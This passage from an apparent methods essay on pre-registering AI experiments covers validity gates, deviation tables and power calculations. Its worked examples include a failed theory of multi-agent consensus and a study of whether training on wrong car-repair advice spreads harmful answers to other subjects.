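Auditors of medical trials needed hours per paper to find discrepancies like these, whereas Gringras lets readers see them in a minute. Disclosing a deviation does not repair it, however, and the one in the last row is the most serious because that check was in effect a validity gate. Only seven answers had scores from both the main grader and the doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. The grader averaged 1.43, and the two doctors averaged 0.14 and 0.00. But Gringras also used a second grader, which agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. It found a gap of 0.22 between patients and doctors, smaller than the main grader's 0.38 but still clearly above zero.

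### From a failed prediction to a new test

*Message capacity* is a good example of what to do after a prediction fails. Its theory was about groups of 32 AI agents discussing whether a claim is true. It predicted that a group could not settle on the wrong answer if its members read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. In 1,414 simulated discussions, groups kept settling on the wrong answer.

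The study attributes the failure to the wording of the claims. Each claim gave the agents a leaning before they read any messages, and the theory had used the average leaning for a different set of claims. With the correct leanings, the theory reproduced the results. This explanation was post hoc, and it left open where the leanings came from. The agents might tend to accept whatever a claim asserts, favor false content, or follow the model's existing beliefs.

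These three explanations make different predictions for reworded claims, and the study registered these predictions before testing. It negated four false claims, so that accepting the new statements became the correct answer. If false content had been attractive, or if the model had been following its own beliefs, the groups would have rejected the new statements. The groups accepted them, as they had tended to accept the originals, a result that only the first explanation had predicted.

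The original test also had a flaw that a rehearsal would have exposed. The theory describes where a discussion ends up eventually, but the experiment stopped after eight rounds. At one setting where, under the theory, the wrong answer should no longer be able to win, a simulation of the theory over eight rounds still produced the wrong answer in 67% of the discussions that started with few correct agents. The registered limit was 20%, so the theory could have failed the test at that setting even if it was right.

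### A proposed procedure

The steps below are a proposal made here on the basis of these examples, not an established standard.

Before the experiment:

1. **Cover every possible result.** Every value of the main measurement should fall into some branch. Name each branch after the outcome, not after an explanation for it.
2. **Write a residual branch.** It should commit the team to an action, a label and a follow-up, and state how likely the team thinks it is.
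3. **Set validity gates.** Choose checks that do not depend on the predicted quantity, and apply them to welcome results as well.
4. **Rehearse the analysis.** Run it on simulated data in which the hypothesis is true, then on data in which it is false. Work out what a model would score by always giving the same answer.
5. **Log the pilots.** Record each version of the prompts, models and graders, including the ones that did not work.
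6. **Write the fallback text.** Draft the sentence that the abstract will contain if each prediction fails.
7. **Register publicly.** Use a registry that dates the plan and does not let anyone delete it.

After the experiment:

1. **Check the gates, then score every prediction as registered.** Do both before discussing what the results might mean.
2. **List the deviations.** Put the registered analysis beside the one actually run, and give the result of both where possible.
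3. **State the construction rule.** Say how the new category came out of the data, and name every other grouping that the team looked at or would have looked at.
4. **Label the category post hoc.** Do this wherever it appears, including the title and the abstract.
5. **Test it on fresh data.** Register the new test, and change whatever could have produced the first result by mistake.

A team without time for all of this should at least do the first three steps and register publicly. It can still write a deviation table after the experiment, but if it adds a branch or a gate then, it will already know which conclusion the addition favors.

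The last step needs more than new questions. Xu and Chen began with an earlier project whose improvement had held up on untouched data. An audit then found that the software had been sending the model the correct answers along with the questions. The replication used the same software, so it had the same fault. In the first two of their registered studies, Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults into the process, one at a time. A replication reproduced the distorted result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate across the two studies.

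Under this procedure, the car-repair team's first plan might have looked like this:

| Result | What the team commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Gate: fewer than 30% of the car-repair answers are harmful | The training was too weak, so score nothing |
| Gate: the grader disagrees with human graders on more than 5 of 100 sample answers | Replace the grader before looking at any totals |
| At least 10% of the 200 other answers are harmful | The prediction that harm spreads passed |
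| More than 2% but less than 10% | The prediction failed, and the paper reports the rate without an explanation |
| At most 2% | Harm stayed in car repair |
| Anything else, such as refusals on most questions | Regrade everything, report that no hypothesis covers the result, and fund 300 new questions |

If both gates had held, the 5% result would have fallen in the fourth row, and the team would have had a failed prediction instead of an unexplained result. A rehearsal would also have shown that a model with a true rate of exactly 10% gives fewer than 20 harmful answers out of 200 almost half the time. The team should therefore either ask more questions or treat results just below 10% as inconclusive.

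### What differs between the two kinds of study

An interpretability plan has to leave room for a search inside the model, while a misgeneralization plan has to allow for differences between training runs. Several parts of the plan therefore differ:

| Part of the plan | Interpretability | Misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The rule for choosing a layer and direction, and the number of versions to try | The training data, the settings and the number of seeds |
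| Control | Random directions of the same length | Models trained on correct advice in the same style |
| Gate | The altered model still writes readable text | The model learned the narrow behaviour |
| Fresh data | New prompts, then other models | New training runs and new questions |

A team can register a training recipe for the next model unchanged, but it can't do the same with a direction, because a direction found in one model has no exact counterpart in another. It can't register "direction 512 controls bad advice" for a model that isn't out yet, for example. It can instead register the procedure that found the direction and predict how large an effect the same procedure will find in the new model.

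### The car-repair team's second study

The team wants to know whether technical questions really attract more harmful answers. In the first study, the rates were 16% for machinery (4 of 25) and 3.4% for everything else (6 of 175). For two groups of equal size, the number of questions needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 0.05 threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 16% and 3.4%, n is about 83.

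That estimate of n is too optimistic, because the team noticed machinery for having the highest count among eight subjects, and a count picked for being the highest tends to overstate the true rate. If the real difference is half as large, with rates of 9.7% and 3.4%, n rises to about 240. The formula is also imprecise when harmful answers are this rare. A standard correction raises the first estimate to about 98 and the second to about 270.

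The team settles on 270 questions in each group. Before anyone writes a question, it chooses five technical subjects, including computer networking so that the test isn't just about machinery again. Someone who has not seen the first results writes the questions, and an additional grader, built on a different language model, marks all the answers.

Adding more questions would still test only one model, so the team also trains six new models on the wrong advice, each with a new seed, and six on correct advice for comparison. If each model were equally likely to give more or fewer harmful answers on technical subjects, all six trained on wrong advice would give more only once in 64 times. But the models all answer the same questions, and a few provocative questions could shift every model's results in the same direction. The plan therefore requires one confidence interval across models and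 another across questions.

The category is supported if the average difference is at least 4 percentage points and both intervals lie above zero. It fails if both intervals lie entirely below 4 points. Any other result is inconclusive and will be described that way in the abstract.

Until that study is finished, the team may publish this sentence:

> One trained model gave 10 harmful answers out of 200, and our plan had no branch for this result. We later compared eight subjects and found the most harmful answers in machinery (4 of 25). This suggests that harm may spread more readily to technical subjects, but we have not tested that hypothesis.

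It may not publish this one:

> Our pre-registered study shows that harm from bad car-repair advice spreads to technical subjects (p = 0.024).

The team registered a study, but its plan never mentioned technical subjects. The p-value also doesn't account for the other seven subjects, and machinery in one model cannot represent technical subjects in general. If the second study supports the category, the team can claim that training on wrong car-repair advice makes this kind of model more harmful on the five subjects it tested. The paper should still report that the original prediction of 10% failed.
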